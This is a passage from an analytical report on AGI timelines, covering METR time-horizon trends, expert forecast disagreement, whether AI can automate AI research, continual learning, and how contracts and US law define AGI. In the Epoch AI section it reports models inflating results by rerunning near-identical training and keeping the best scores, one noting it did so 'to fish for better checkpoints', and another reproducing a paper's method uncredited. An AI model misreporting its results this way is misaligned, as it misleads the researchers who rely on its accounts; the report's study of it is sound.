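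If a working week is 40 hours and that rate continues, AI would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027 and year-long ones around the middle of 2028. Under this definition, requiring tasks 12 times as long would delay AGI by only about a year, because task length grows exponentially and each doubling takes the same time.

There is good reason to doubt that the rate will stay constant. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes up a large share of companies' spending on computing. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no return so far to the old pace of seven months.

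Long tasks are also hard to measure. In January, only 31 of METR's 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours with that set of tasks were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

Errors in the human times may matter less than they seem to. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A consistent error in the human times could make the time horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month rate. The analysis couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too.

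### A day of which work?

The kind of task is a bigger problem than its length. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR likens the times it records for humans to those of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, so an AI with an eight-hour time horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

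METR expects AI's time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, which take about 13 months if horizons double every four months and 23 months if they double every seven. If AI's time horizon in some occupation were 1,000 times shorter than in software but grew at the same rate, that occupation would lag software by more than three years at the faster rate and nearly six at the slower one.

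Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI can fall this far behind even within AI research. For models from OpenAI and Google, he compares each company's internal figure with a time horizon he estimates from the same model's general benchmark scores. At an 80 per cent success rate, his estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, moving from tidy tests to a company's real research would therefore delay the date by about 20 months, slightly more than raising the standard from a day's work to a month's would.

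Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such projections implied. If so, 20 months is too short. His comparison relies on estimated time horizons instead of METR's direct measurements, and his figures don't cover Anthropic, which may be ahead. Real research also includes tasks that nobody could complete, which would make any worker look worse. A large gap between tests and real work is still plausible.

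According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's latest tests asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A definition of AGI that includes this kind of judgement could give a much later date than one based on software, but we don't have a reliable growth rate for estimating how much later.

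### Why the dates spread apart

Leaders once seemed to agree more about when AGI would arrive. Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, says that less than two years before the article, the chief executives had fairly similar forecasts for the late 2020s. By the time it appeared, Amodei and Musk were talking about the end of 2026, Hassabis was talking about a wait of up to another decade, and Altman was talking about AGI as already past. This may exaggerate the earlier agreement, since Hassabis's estimate in 2023 already stretched to a decade, but the dates had become more scattered.

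Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, explains why people disagree more about the definition of AGI as it gets closer by comparing it with driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. For a driver leaving New York, "the Bay Area" is a precise enough destination, because the roughly 50 miles between San Francisco and San Jose hardly matter on a journey of nearly 3,000. Once the driver is 50 miles from San Francisco, choosing San Jose instead could make a large difference to the time left.

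The choice of AGI definition matters more when the predicted dates are closer. Suppose that in 2010 someone expected minimal AGI in 2040 and full AGI in 2044. She could have said "in about 30 years" for either without needing to specify which she meant. If she now expects them in 2028 and 2032, minimal AGI is about a year away and full AGI is more than five years away, so the same four-year gap makes up most of the wait for full AGI.

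The comparison explains why an old ambiguity has become hard to ignore. It doesn't explain why forecasts based on a single definition change, and it assumes that the gaps between definitions are fixed. AI has improved much faster at mathematics and programming than at housework, so it has made more progress toward a definition based on the first two than toward one that includes housework. Some definitions have already been met. People who think that AGI means "general at any level" believe we already have it.

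The spread has also narrowed since that article, mainly because Hassabis now expects faster progress. The end of his range and Altman's date are about three years apart.

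## How much disagreement remains under one definition?

Shane Legg has found that people who give very different dates for AGI sometimes agree with him about what will happen, but define the term differently. A good deal of disagreement remains even when everyone answers the same question.

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues at RAND wrote that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come and how dangerous it will be. They reviewed other people's research and collected no data of their own, so their claim is only as reliable as the studies behind it. One of those studies is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts discussed the risks from AI for months and still disagreed substantially at the end. This suggests that sharing information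 doesn't always lead people to agree, though the participants were debating AI's risks and not a date for AGI.

### One milestone, two very different dates

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert saw a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Sarma and colleagues, the most confident quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 per cent or more, and the least confident quarter at 30 per cent or less.

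These percentages imply very different dates. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, 81 per cent by the end of 2040 implies a median date of about 2032, and 30 per cent implies about 2055. If the chance instead starts near zero and rises steadily, the medians are about 2036 and 2047. Experts answering the same question therefore differed by 11 to 23 years, more than the three to six years that Legg puts between minimal and full AGI.

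Claude settled the question a year after the survey by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is a Millennium Prize problem. On the squared-error score used earlier for Amodei and Musk, where lower is better, an expert who said 81 per cent gets 0.04 and one who said 30 per cent gets 0.49. The optimists were right about this question but may not be right about AGI, since AI has progressed fastest in fields like mathematics where a computer can check the work.

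### What Anthropic's staff expect

Anthropic's staff and the American public also disagree about when AI will reach the same milestone. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults.

The company surveyed 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026. The survey listed eight tasks, from everyday emails to the Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled professional (박정환, 2026, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study). Respondents had to ignore whether any company would use AI for the task. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do, which suggests that they understood most of the tasks similarly and disagreed mainly about the future.

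The adults could answer "don't know", and the analysis leaves out the 12 to 21 per cent, depending on the question, who did. Leaving them out can't explain the gap, because even if 21 per cent gave that answer to the Nobel question and all of them expected such a discovery, the adults' figure would rise only to about 52 per cent. When the pollsters repeated the survey in September, after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, the adults' figure was 44 per cent.

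Some of the gap probably reflects who works at Anthropic, because people who expect rapid progress have more reason to apply. Staff also have different experience of AI. Among people who use it at work, 59 per cent of staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 per cent of the adults. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75 per cent of their own work by 2030, while employed adults expected 28 per cent. That comparison is less telling than the Nobel one, because an Anthropic programmer and a hospital porter are answering about very different jobs.

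The 91 per cent figure also overstates how much the staff agree. Someone who is 55 per cent sure of a discovery by 2030 and someone who is 99 per cent sure can both say they expect one. The staff were almost evenly split on whether AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their work by then, with just over half expecting it to. This fits RAND's claim that colleagues with the same information can disagree.

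Sarma and colleagues also group forecasters by their beliefs about the technology, using a broad definition of AGI close to the one in OpenAI's charter. People who think today's methods are enough, given more computing power and gradual improvements, expect AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Those who think AGI needs a few new ideas tend to say the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who think deep learning will hit fundamental limits say the 2050s or later.

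These groups are only a rough guide to individuals' views. RAND counts Yann LeCun among those who want a new approach, but his predicted dates, about 2029 to 2034, are mostly earlier than that group's. The three questions of fact that best explain why the leaders disagree are whether AI can soon automate AI research, whether continual learning needs a breakthrough, and how fast skill at a computer carries over to laboratories and physical work.

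### Can AI soon automate AI research?

Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis debated AI timelines at Davos in January 2026, and the World Economic Forum published a transcript. Amodei's forecast relied on a loop in which models that are good at coding and AI research help build the next models, which are better at both. Some of his engineers already left the coding to AI, and he thought it might do most or all of a software engineer's job within six to 12 months. He accepted that AI couldn't speed up some parts of the loop, such as making chips or waiting for a model to train. He could imagine powerful AI taking a few years, but found it very hard to see how it could take longer.

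Hassabis agreed that AI was already helping with code and some research. He could see the loop working in coding and mathematics, where people can check an answer quickly, but he called closing it completely "an unknown". For messier fields, he said, "You may need AGI itself". If they do need it, the loop can't lead to AGI in those fields, because it would only work once AGI existed.

Amodei said that his difference with Hassabis over dates "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". A hypothetical project shows how this could be true. Suppose 60 per cent of its time goes on thinking, coding and analysis, and 40 per cent on waiting for chips and training runs. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, that part shrinks to 6 per cent of the original time. The whole project then takes 46 per cent as long, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Hassabis's range that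 January was five to ten years. At 2.2 times the speed, it shrinks to 2.3 to 4.6 years, which is close to Amodei's "few years".

By the same arithmetic, research would go at most 2.5 times as fast even if the thinking and coding took no time at all, because the waiting would remain. Companies may also need more and more automation just to keep up the present pace, according to Sarma and colleagues. In that case, AI could do most of the research without AGI arriving any sooner than the current trend suggests.

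There is good evidence for Amodei's side. Kinniment and colleagues at METR found in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, and that the best models could do software tasks that take a person about a week. Reports from engineers are weaker evidence, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are far better, but the trial is still a reason to trust measurements more than engineers' own impressions.

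The best evidence for Hassabis's caution comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI could make a discovery comparable to a recent one by human researchers. That discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and cut them off from the internet. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip, or about four months on a single chip, and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

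Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's gain. A generous assessment would give it 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, although their own notes indicated that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Keeping the best score inflates the result because every run involves some luck. If luck typically moves a score by two points either way, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about three points above the true figure.

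The models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as thinking of one. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method without mentioning where it came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several failed experiments. Even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, the model did worse than the original researchers.

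The test is harsh in one respect, because Epoch AI picked a human project that had already succeeded, and most human researchers given the same computing budget would probably not have discovered anything as good. A company can also run many attempts. If each had a 1 per cent chance of producing a useful method, 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. But someone would then have to find it among 300 attempts that might all be reported as successes, and misleading reports like those of Sol and Fable 5 would make that very slow.

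Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they also say progress has been exceptionally fast. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six newer models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts.

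These results seem hard to reconcile with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same month. One likely reason is that a computer can check with certainty whether a proof is correct, whereas a training run is expensive and its score depends partly on luck. On present evidence, Amodei was right about how fast AI would take over the engineering, and Hassabis was right that research would be harder to hand over to AI.

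If AI does automate AI research soon, Hassabis's date should move earlier, though his October estimate of two to three years leaves less room for this than his January one did. LeCun's might move earlier too, because automated researchers could invent the kind of system that he thinks language models can never become. (Some sceptics reply that today's models can't make the conceptual leap needed to invent their own replacement.)

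If AI doesn't take over the work of building better AI, Amodei's date for powerful AI moves later. Elon Musk's date for superhuman digital work probably does too, since AI research is digital work. Amodei said at Davos that whether powerful AI was "a few more years" away or almost here would depend on how well AI builds AI, so he seems to expect a delay of years rather than decades. Sam Altman's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 would also slip, but his forecast of an internal AGI by the end of 2026 would not, because it depends on what OpenAI decides to call AGI.

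### Does continual learning need a breakthrough?

Today's models finish most of their learning before anyone uses them. Hassabis said at Davos that researchers would need to solve continual learning and world models if self-improvement didn't "deliver the goods on its own". He therefore thinks self-improvement might solve the problem or get around it. Amodei's forecast of one to two years leaves very little time to make a fundamental discovery and build it into a product, so he must think either that AI doesn't need continual learning or that a solution is close.

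Notes and long context windows might let a model manage without a network that keeps learning. An agent that writes 500 words of notes each working day will have about 125,000 words after a year, the length of a long novel, and a model can read that much before it starts work each morning. Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3, the test built around unfamiliar games, when OpenAI's software let it keep more of its earlier reasoning, which suggests that such arrangements can help a lot. Developers have also lengthened the tasks that models can do from minutes to about a week without giving them a network that keeps learning.

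However, neither result provides much evidence about learning a job over many months. The games are short, and METR's self-contained tasks rarely depend on a year's experience in a job, which is where continual learning would help most.

Notes also capture skills less well than facts. A new accountant might learn over six months that one client always sends his receipts late and that another rounds figures up when he's worried. She could write those facts down, but she would find it much harder to write down how she noticed them, or how she now spots a suspicious invoice at a glance. An AI with a year of notes might know everything in the file and still read each invoice as it did on its first day.

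Nobody seems to have published a study that puts an AI and a new employee in the same job for six months and compares how much each improves. Such a study would settle whether notes are enough. If they were, the AI would keep improving as fast as the person. If it improved for the first week and then stopped, that would be strong evidence that the AI was missing something.

If continual learning needs a breakthrough, Amodei's date for powerful AI and Legg's date for minimal AGI would both move later. Amodei's powerful AI has to outdo people at everything a remote worker does, and many remote jobs depend on months of experience. Legg counts learning new skills over a long period among the ordinary abilities that AI still lacks. Hassabis's date would move less because he has long allowed for one or two breakthroughs, though his latest estimate leaves little time for them.

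If notes and longer context turn out to be enough, Hassabis's and Andrej Karpathy's dates would move earlier. Karpathy estimated a decade partly because agents couldn't remember what people told them. Ilya Sutskever's date might not change, because he is predicting a machine that learns as well as a person, and an AI could do a job well from its notes without learning that well.

### From the computer to the laboratory

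Hassabis argued at Davos that AI might master everything on a screen and still be slow to change chemistry or plumbing. A programmer can find out in seconds whether code runs, but a chemist may have to make a compound and test it to learn whether a prediction was right. He added that his view of AGI includes robots, and that the need to work with hardware could limit how fast AI improves itself.

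Experiments limit progress less than this suggests if AI can make many of them unnecessary. Suppose a chemist spends one day designing a compound and 15 days making and testing it, and needs 20 rounds, or 320 days, to find one that works. An AI that designs instantly but no better than the chemist saves only 20 days. If its designs are also good enough that it needs only five rounds, it finishes in 75 days, even though each experiment still takes 15. Hassabis raised almost the same question of how much experiment AI can replace when he wondered on stage how far engineering and mathematics alone could go in solving the natural sciences.

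His own company has produced one of the best examples of how far they can go. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which biologists used to work out one at a time by experiment. But it could learn this only because laboratories had spent decades measuring protein shapes. Many fields have no such collection of answers, and someone would have to do the experiments to create one.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) shows, from 207,000 research sessions, that scientists use AI more for some parts of their work than others. Light use for a task doesn't show that AI is bad at it. A scientist pipetting samples, for example, has little reason to open a chatbot.

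Sceptics' strongest evidence comes from physical work. Kahn quotes LeCun as saying that language models have succeeded "because language is easy", while there are still no household robots. But Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts have moved much earlier, even for definitions of AGI that require some robotics skill. These forecasts are only beliefs, and forecasters may have given more weight to rapid progress in software than to slower progress in robotics.

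If AI's ability at a computer carries over quickly to the physical world, LeCun's date would move earlier, because his human-level AI has to cope with that world. So would Hassabis's date when he includes robots in AGI. More of the American public might also come to agree with Anthropic staff about Nobel-level discoveries, since many such discoveries depend on experiments.

If AI's progress in digital work carries over slowly to physical work, LeCun's date and the date for Hassabis's broader definition would both move later. Musk's forecast for digital work would not change, because he excluded "shaping atoms", but his forecast that AI would "beat all fields" by 2028 would be less likely to hold if it includes laboratory science. Amodei's date would move only a little. His powerful AI needs no body and can direct people and equipment through a computer, so slow experiments would mainly delay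 what it achieves after it arrives. They could also delay its arrival if AI needed years of laboratory results to become better than a Nobel-winning biologist.

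## Do money and law shape the definitions?

Leaders may also choose their definitions and dates for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Until April 2026, the arrival of AGI would have ended some of Microsoft's most valuable rights under its contract with OpenAI. Nearly everyone who has given a well-known date for AGI works for a company that needs investors or customers to believe in AI.

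### The Microsoft clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which offered Microsoft a licence to "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The licence would not extend to AGI, but OpenAI's only published definition of AGI was in its charter, which leaves "most" and "outperform" undefined.

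OpenAI's non-profit board, then six people, was to decide when the company had reached AGI. According to VentureBeat, the AGI system would then be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", where IP (intellectual property) means OpenAI's models and methods. Willison describes the effect more broadly, saying it would void Microsoft's commercial rights. Even on VentureBeat's narrower account, Microsoft would have kept rights only to the older models, which customers would soon have stopped wanting.

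The clause fitted OpenAI's mission, since OpenAI could hardly promise AGI to all of humanity if it had already sold the rights. But it also meant OpenAI would gain by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft would lose. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and Fortune (2025) reports that it worried about a premature declaration.

In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define AGI by the profits OpenAI's systems could generate, not by their intelligence. The Information, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* covers the same report.

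The figure makes some sense as a rule about who gets paid first. OpenAI's early investors had accepted a cap on their returns, and the rule meant OpenAI couldn't use AGI to leave its partnership with Microsoft until it could afford to pay those investors in full.

The $100 billion profit threshold is a very poor definition of AGI. Profit depends on competition as well as ability. If OpenAI alone had a machine that could do all office work, it could charge enough to make $100 billion. If five companies had equally good machines, they might compete until none of them made much profit, and the same machine would no longer count as AGI. A narrow program that was extremely good at choosing advertisements might qualify. The phrase "able to generate" also leaves room for argument, because OpenAI might claim that a system could earn the money long before it had.

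### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, tried to use the clause against the company. In February 2024 he sued it in a San Francisco court, arguing among other things that GPT-4, released in 2023, was already AGI, which would put it outside Microsoft's licence. He asked the court to rule on the question and cited a paper in which Microsoft researchers had called GPT-4 an early but incomplete version of AGI. OpenAI denied that GPT-4 was AGI.

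The court would have had to choose a definition of AGI to decide the point, but Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He sued again in federal court that August, mainly over whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises to run it for the public good.

Musk's public forecasts contradicted his first complaint. In May 2024, while that suit was still open, he predicted AGI for the following year. Lawyers often make any argument that might help their client, so the complaint is poor evidence of what Musk believed. But it is one of the clearest cases of someone using an easier definition of AGI when he stood to gain.

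### How the clause ended

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any models built after AGI. Three other arrangements still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud company offering OpenAI's models to developers, would last until AGI.
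- Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

OpenAI owed Microsoft roughly 20 per cent of its revenue, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, so it still had a strong reason to want the panel to verify AGI early. Microsoft would have lost less than before. If the panel had verified AGI at the end of 2028, Microsoft would have lost two years of access to research methods but kept access to the models for another four. It also owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so it would have recovered some of the lost revenue as a shareholder.

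The announcement did not name the panel's members or the definition they would use. A joint statement that Microsoft published in February 2026 said the "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, but did not give it. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the panel would judge a machine's abilities or its profits.

The clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced that day, Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but other companies can now have one too. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

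The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) interpreted it the same way. Greg Brockman confirmed this in September at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Siegler reports that when a journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept."

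| Period | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What AGI would have ended |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to 2023 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's rights to the AGI system and later ones |
| 2023 to October 2025 | OpenAI, reportedly using a $100 billion profit test | The same rights |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, then a panel of experts | Exclusive rights, access to research methods and revenue payments |
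| Since 27 April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

The change affects how much weight to give OpenAI's statements. Before April, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to a panel, and Microsoft would have had billions of dollars at stake in disputing it. OpenAI can now call a system AGI without anyone checking. After the change, Sam Altman forecast that OpenAI would have an internal AGI by the end of 2026.

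### AGI in American law

Congress has written AGI into law without defining it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual act that authorises American defence spending, sets up a committee of senior defence officials to plan for advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem", but not AGI.

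Senator Mike Rounds introduced an earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), in July 2025 that did define AGI. It described AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. The bill also proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with nearly the same members as the act's committee. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier version of the defence act used the same definition. Congress dropped the definition and took AGI out of the committee's name before the act passed.

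The bill's definition would have been easy to meet. A system needed only the "potential" to match people, so a model might qualify before it had matched them at any task. The bill also didn't specify which people to compare it with. The argument that GPT-4 was AGI would have been stronger under this wording than under OpenAI's charter.

Leaving AGI undefined does less harm in this law than it would in a contract, because no payment or licence depends on whether AGI has arrived. The committee only has to study the subject and report by 31 January 2027. It can start with systems that "approach" AGI, so it doesn't need to know exactly what counts as AGI. Its authority ends on 31 December 2027. Musk expects AI to master all digital work by then, but most of the other leaders predict that AGI will arrive later.

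In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan offered a stricter definition for the next year's defence bill. U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) defines AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". The domains it lists include:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications
- hacking
- acting autonomously
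- persuasion
- research and development
- self-improvement.

Here the comparison is with experts, and the list covers abilities that worry a defence department. A machine that could design weapons and break into computer networks would meet much of the definition, while one that wrote superb novels and ran an accounting firm might not qualify. Harrigan has no product to sell, so his example shows that a definition can reflect its writer's purposes even without a commercial motive. His amendment would also have the Pentagon define several tiers of AGI, which suggests that he did not think a single threshold would be enough.

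The White House has gone furthest in choosing a term before defining it. On 29 September 2026 it published an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order tells federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Taken literally, the new name would cover a program that sorts an agency's mail, which is neither superintelligence nor AGI as this report uses those terms.

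### The case that leaders define AGI to suit their business

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue more broadly in *The AI Con* (2025) that "AI" is mainly a marketing term for a collection of different technologies. In their view, promises that AI will save the world and warnings that it will destroy it both help the companies selling it, by making their products look more powerful than they are.

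The strongest version of this argument, applied to AGI, doesn't require anyone to lie. Building the largest models costs more than many AI companies earn, so they need investors who expect AGI to bring an enormous reward later. A predicted date two or three years away is close enough to make investors hurry, but too far away for anyone to check before they invest. A vague definition then lets the company announce success if it needs good news, or move the date if it doesn't. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term, and sees Brockman's welcome to the AGI era as an example.

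The Microsoft contract may be the best evidence for this view. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by the work a machine could do, but OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest commercial partner, reportedly used a sum of money instead when they needed a definition they could enforce.

If commercial interest explains the predicted dates, leaders who are raising money should give early ones, and several have. Musk told xAI's staff in December 2025 that AGI might come in 2026, and xAI announced a $20 billion funding round the next month. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that there was "a decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years, and Anthropic raised $30 billion in February. Also in February, Altman called AGI "pretty close" while OpenAI was announcing new funding and partners. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Directions on Microsoft.

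The overlap between early forecasts and fundraising is weaker evidence than it looks, because AI companies are raising money much of the time. If a company talks to investors for eight months of the year, about two-thirds of its leader's forecasts will fall in those months even if fundraising has no influence on them. A convincing pattern would also need forecasts from the other four months, and those would have to predict later dates.

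### The people who raised money with late dates

Founders can attract investors without committing to an early date. Yann LeCun raised more than $1 billion for AMI Labs in March 2026 despite rejecting the early dates. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence has also raised billions of dollars, although his predicted range extends to 2045.

LeCun has a financial interest in this debate, however. AMI Labs is building an alternative to large language models, so his claim that language models can't reach human level is also the main reason to invest in his company. If Amodei is right, much of AMI's research might be unnecessary.

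Their beliefs about the technology are a more obvious reason than commercial interest for Amodei to found a company that builds language models and for LeCun to found one that aims to replace them. A critic could still say that leaders predict whatever makes their own company look like a good investment. That fits every leader, including Amodei with his early date and LeCun with his late one, but it doesn't explain why they chose to found such different companies.

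OpenAI's behaviour under the Microsoft clause is also some evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that companies define AGI purely for short-term gain. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI for almost seven years, but it never formally did so. Altman informally claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had built AGI, but he withdrew the claim within days. A company motivated only by short-term gain might have tried harder to defend it.

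But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay quiet. It relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and after 2023 it would reportedly have had to show that its systems could make $100 billion. Just over four months after the clause ended, Brockman welcomed people to the AGI era. He may have felt free to say what he had believed for some time, or he may have noticed that using the phrase now had few consequences. GPT-6 Astra was also a better model than anything OpenAI had in April, so the timing alone doesn't show why he said it.

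### Belief can come before the business

Leaders with a commercial interest in AGI would tend to predict earlier dates even if all the leaders were honest, because people who expect AGI soon have the most reason to start a company to build it. The clearest example is Shane Legg, who was already predicting AGI for the 2020s about ten years before he co-founded DeepMind, so a wish to promote the company can't explain that forecast.

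This supports Legg's sincerity more than it supports the forecasts of company leaders as a group. Suppose 100 researchers honestly predict when AGI will arrive, with five choosing each year from 2028 to 2047. Their average prediction is mid-2037. If investors fund only the ten with the earliest dates to start companies, every funded researcher will have predicted 2028 or 2029. None of them has exaggerated, but anyone who listens only to heads of companies will hear a date about nine years earlier than the average researcher's. Investors who choose founders confident that AGI is near can therefore bias public forecasts without changing anyone's mind.

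Forecasters with a stake in the answer can still be right, so their records are a better guide than their motives to how much to trust them. AI leaders see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders don't. Amodei's expectation of rapid progress has held up well in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's outside experts, by contrast, expected AI to become capable of three-hour software tasks later than it did. Musk had access to much of the same kind of information as other AI leaders, but he was wrong about 2025.

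### What would tell the explanations apart

The best evidence would come from what leaders say and do when they aren't trying to impress investors, such as how they budget privately. A company that publicly predicts AGI in 2028 but plans to hire thousands more programmers in 2030 probably doesn't believe its own date. The prediction is more likely to be sincere if the company's internal plans assume that AI will be doing most of the work by 2028.

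Some public evidence suggests that AI leaders are sincere about AGI. In their October 2025 agreement, Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated rights to models built after AGI and set those rights to end in 2032. Companies that thought AGI was only a slogan would have had little reason to negotiate about what came after it. The agreement doesn't show that either company thought AGI was likely by 2032, since businesses also insure against unlikely events. Amodei's caution about buying computing power also suggests that he is really uncertain about the timing. A leader who only wanted to hurry investors would be unlikely to stress how costly a mistake about timing could be.

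Researchers could also test whether a leader's forecasts change with his interests. They could collect every forecast he has made and compare those from the months before a funding round with those from the months after it. If his predicted dates regularly became earlier before a round and later after it, with no new results to explain the change, that would be strong evidence for Bender and Hanna's view. If former employees kept the same dates after leaving and selling their shares, money would look less important.

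A leader could also remove some of the doubt by publishing a fixed definition, a probability for each year and the names of outside judges. A bet would add a financial cost for being wrong, but it would have to be large enough to matter to the leader. Musk is so rich that accepting or ignoring Gary Marcus's million-dollar bet would reveal little about what he believes.
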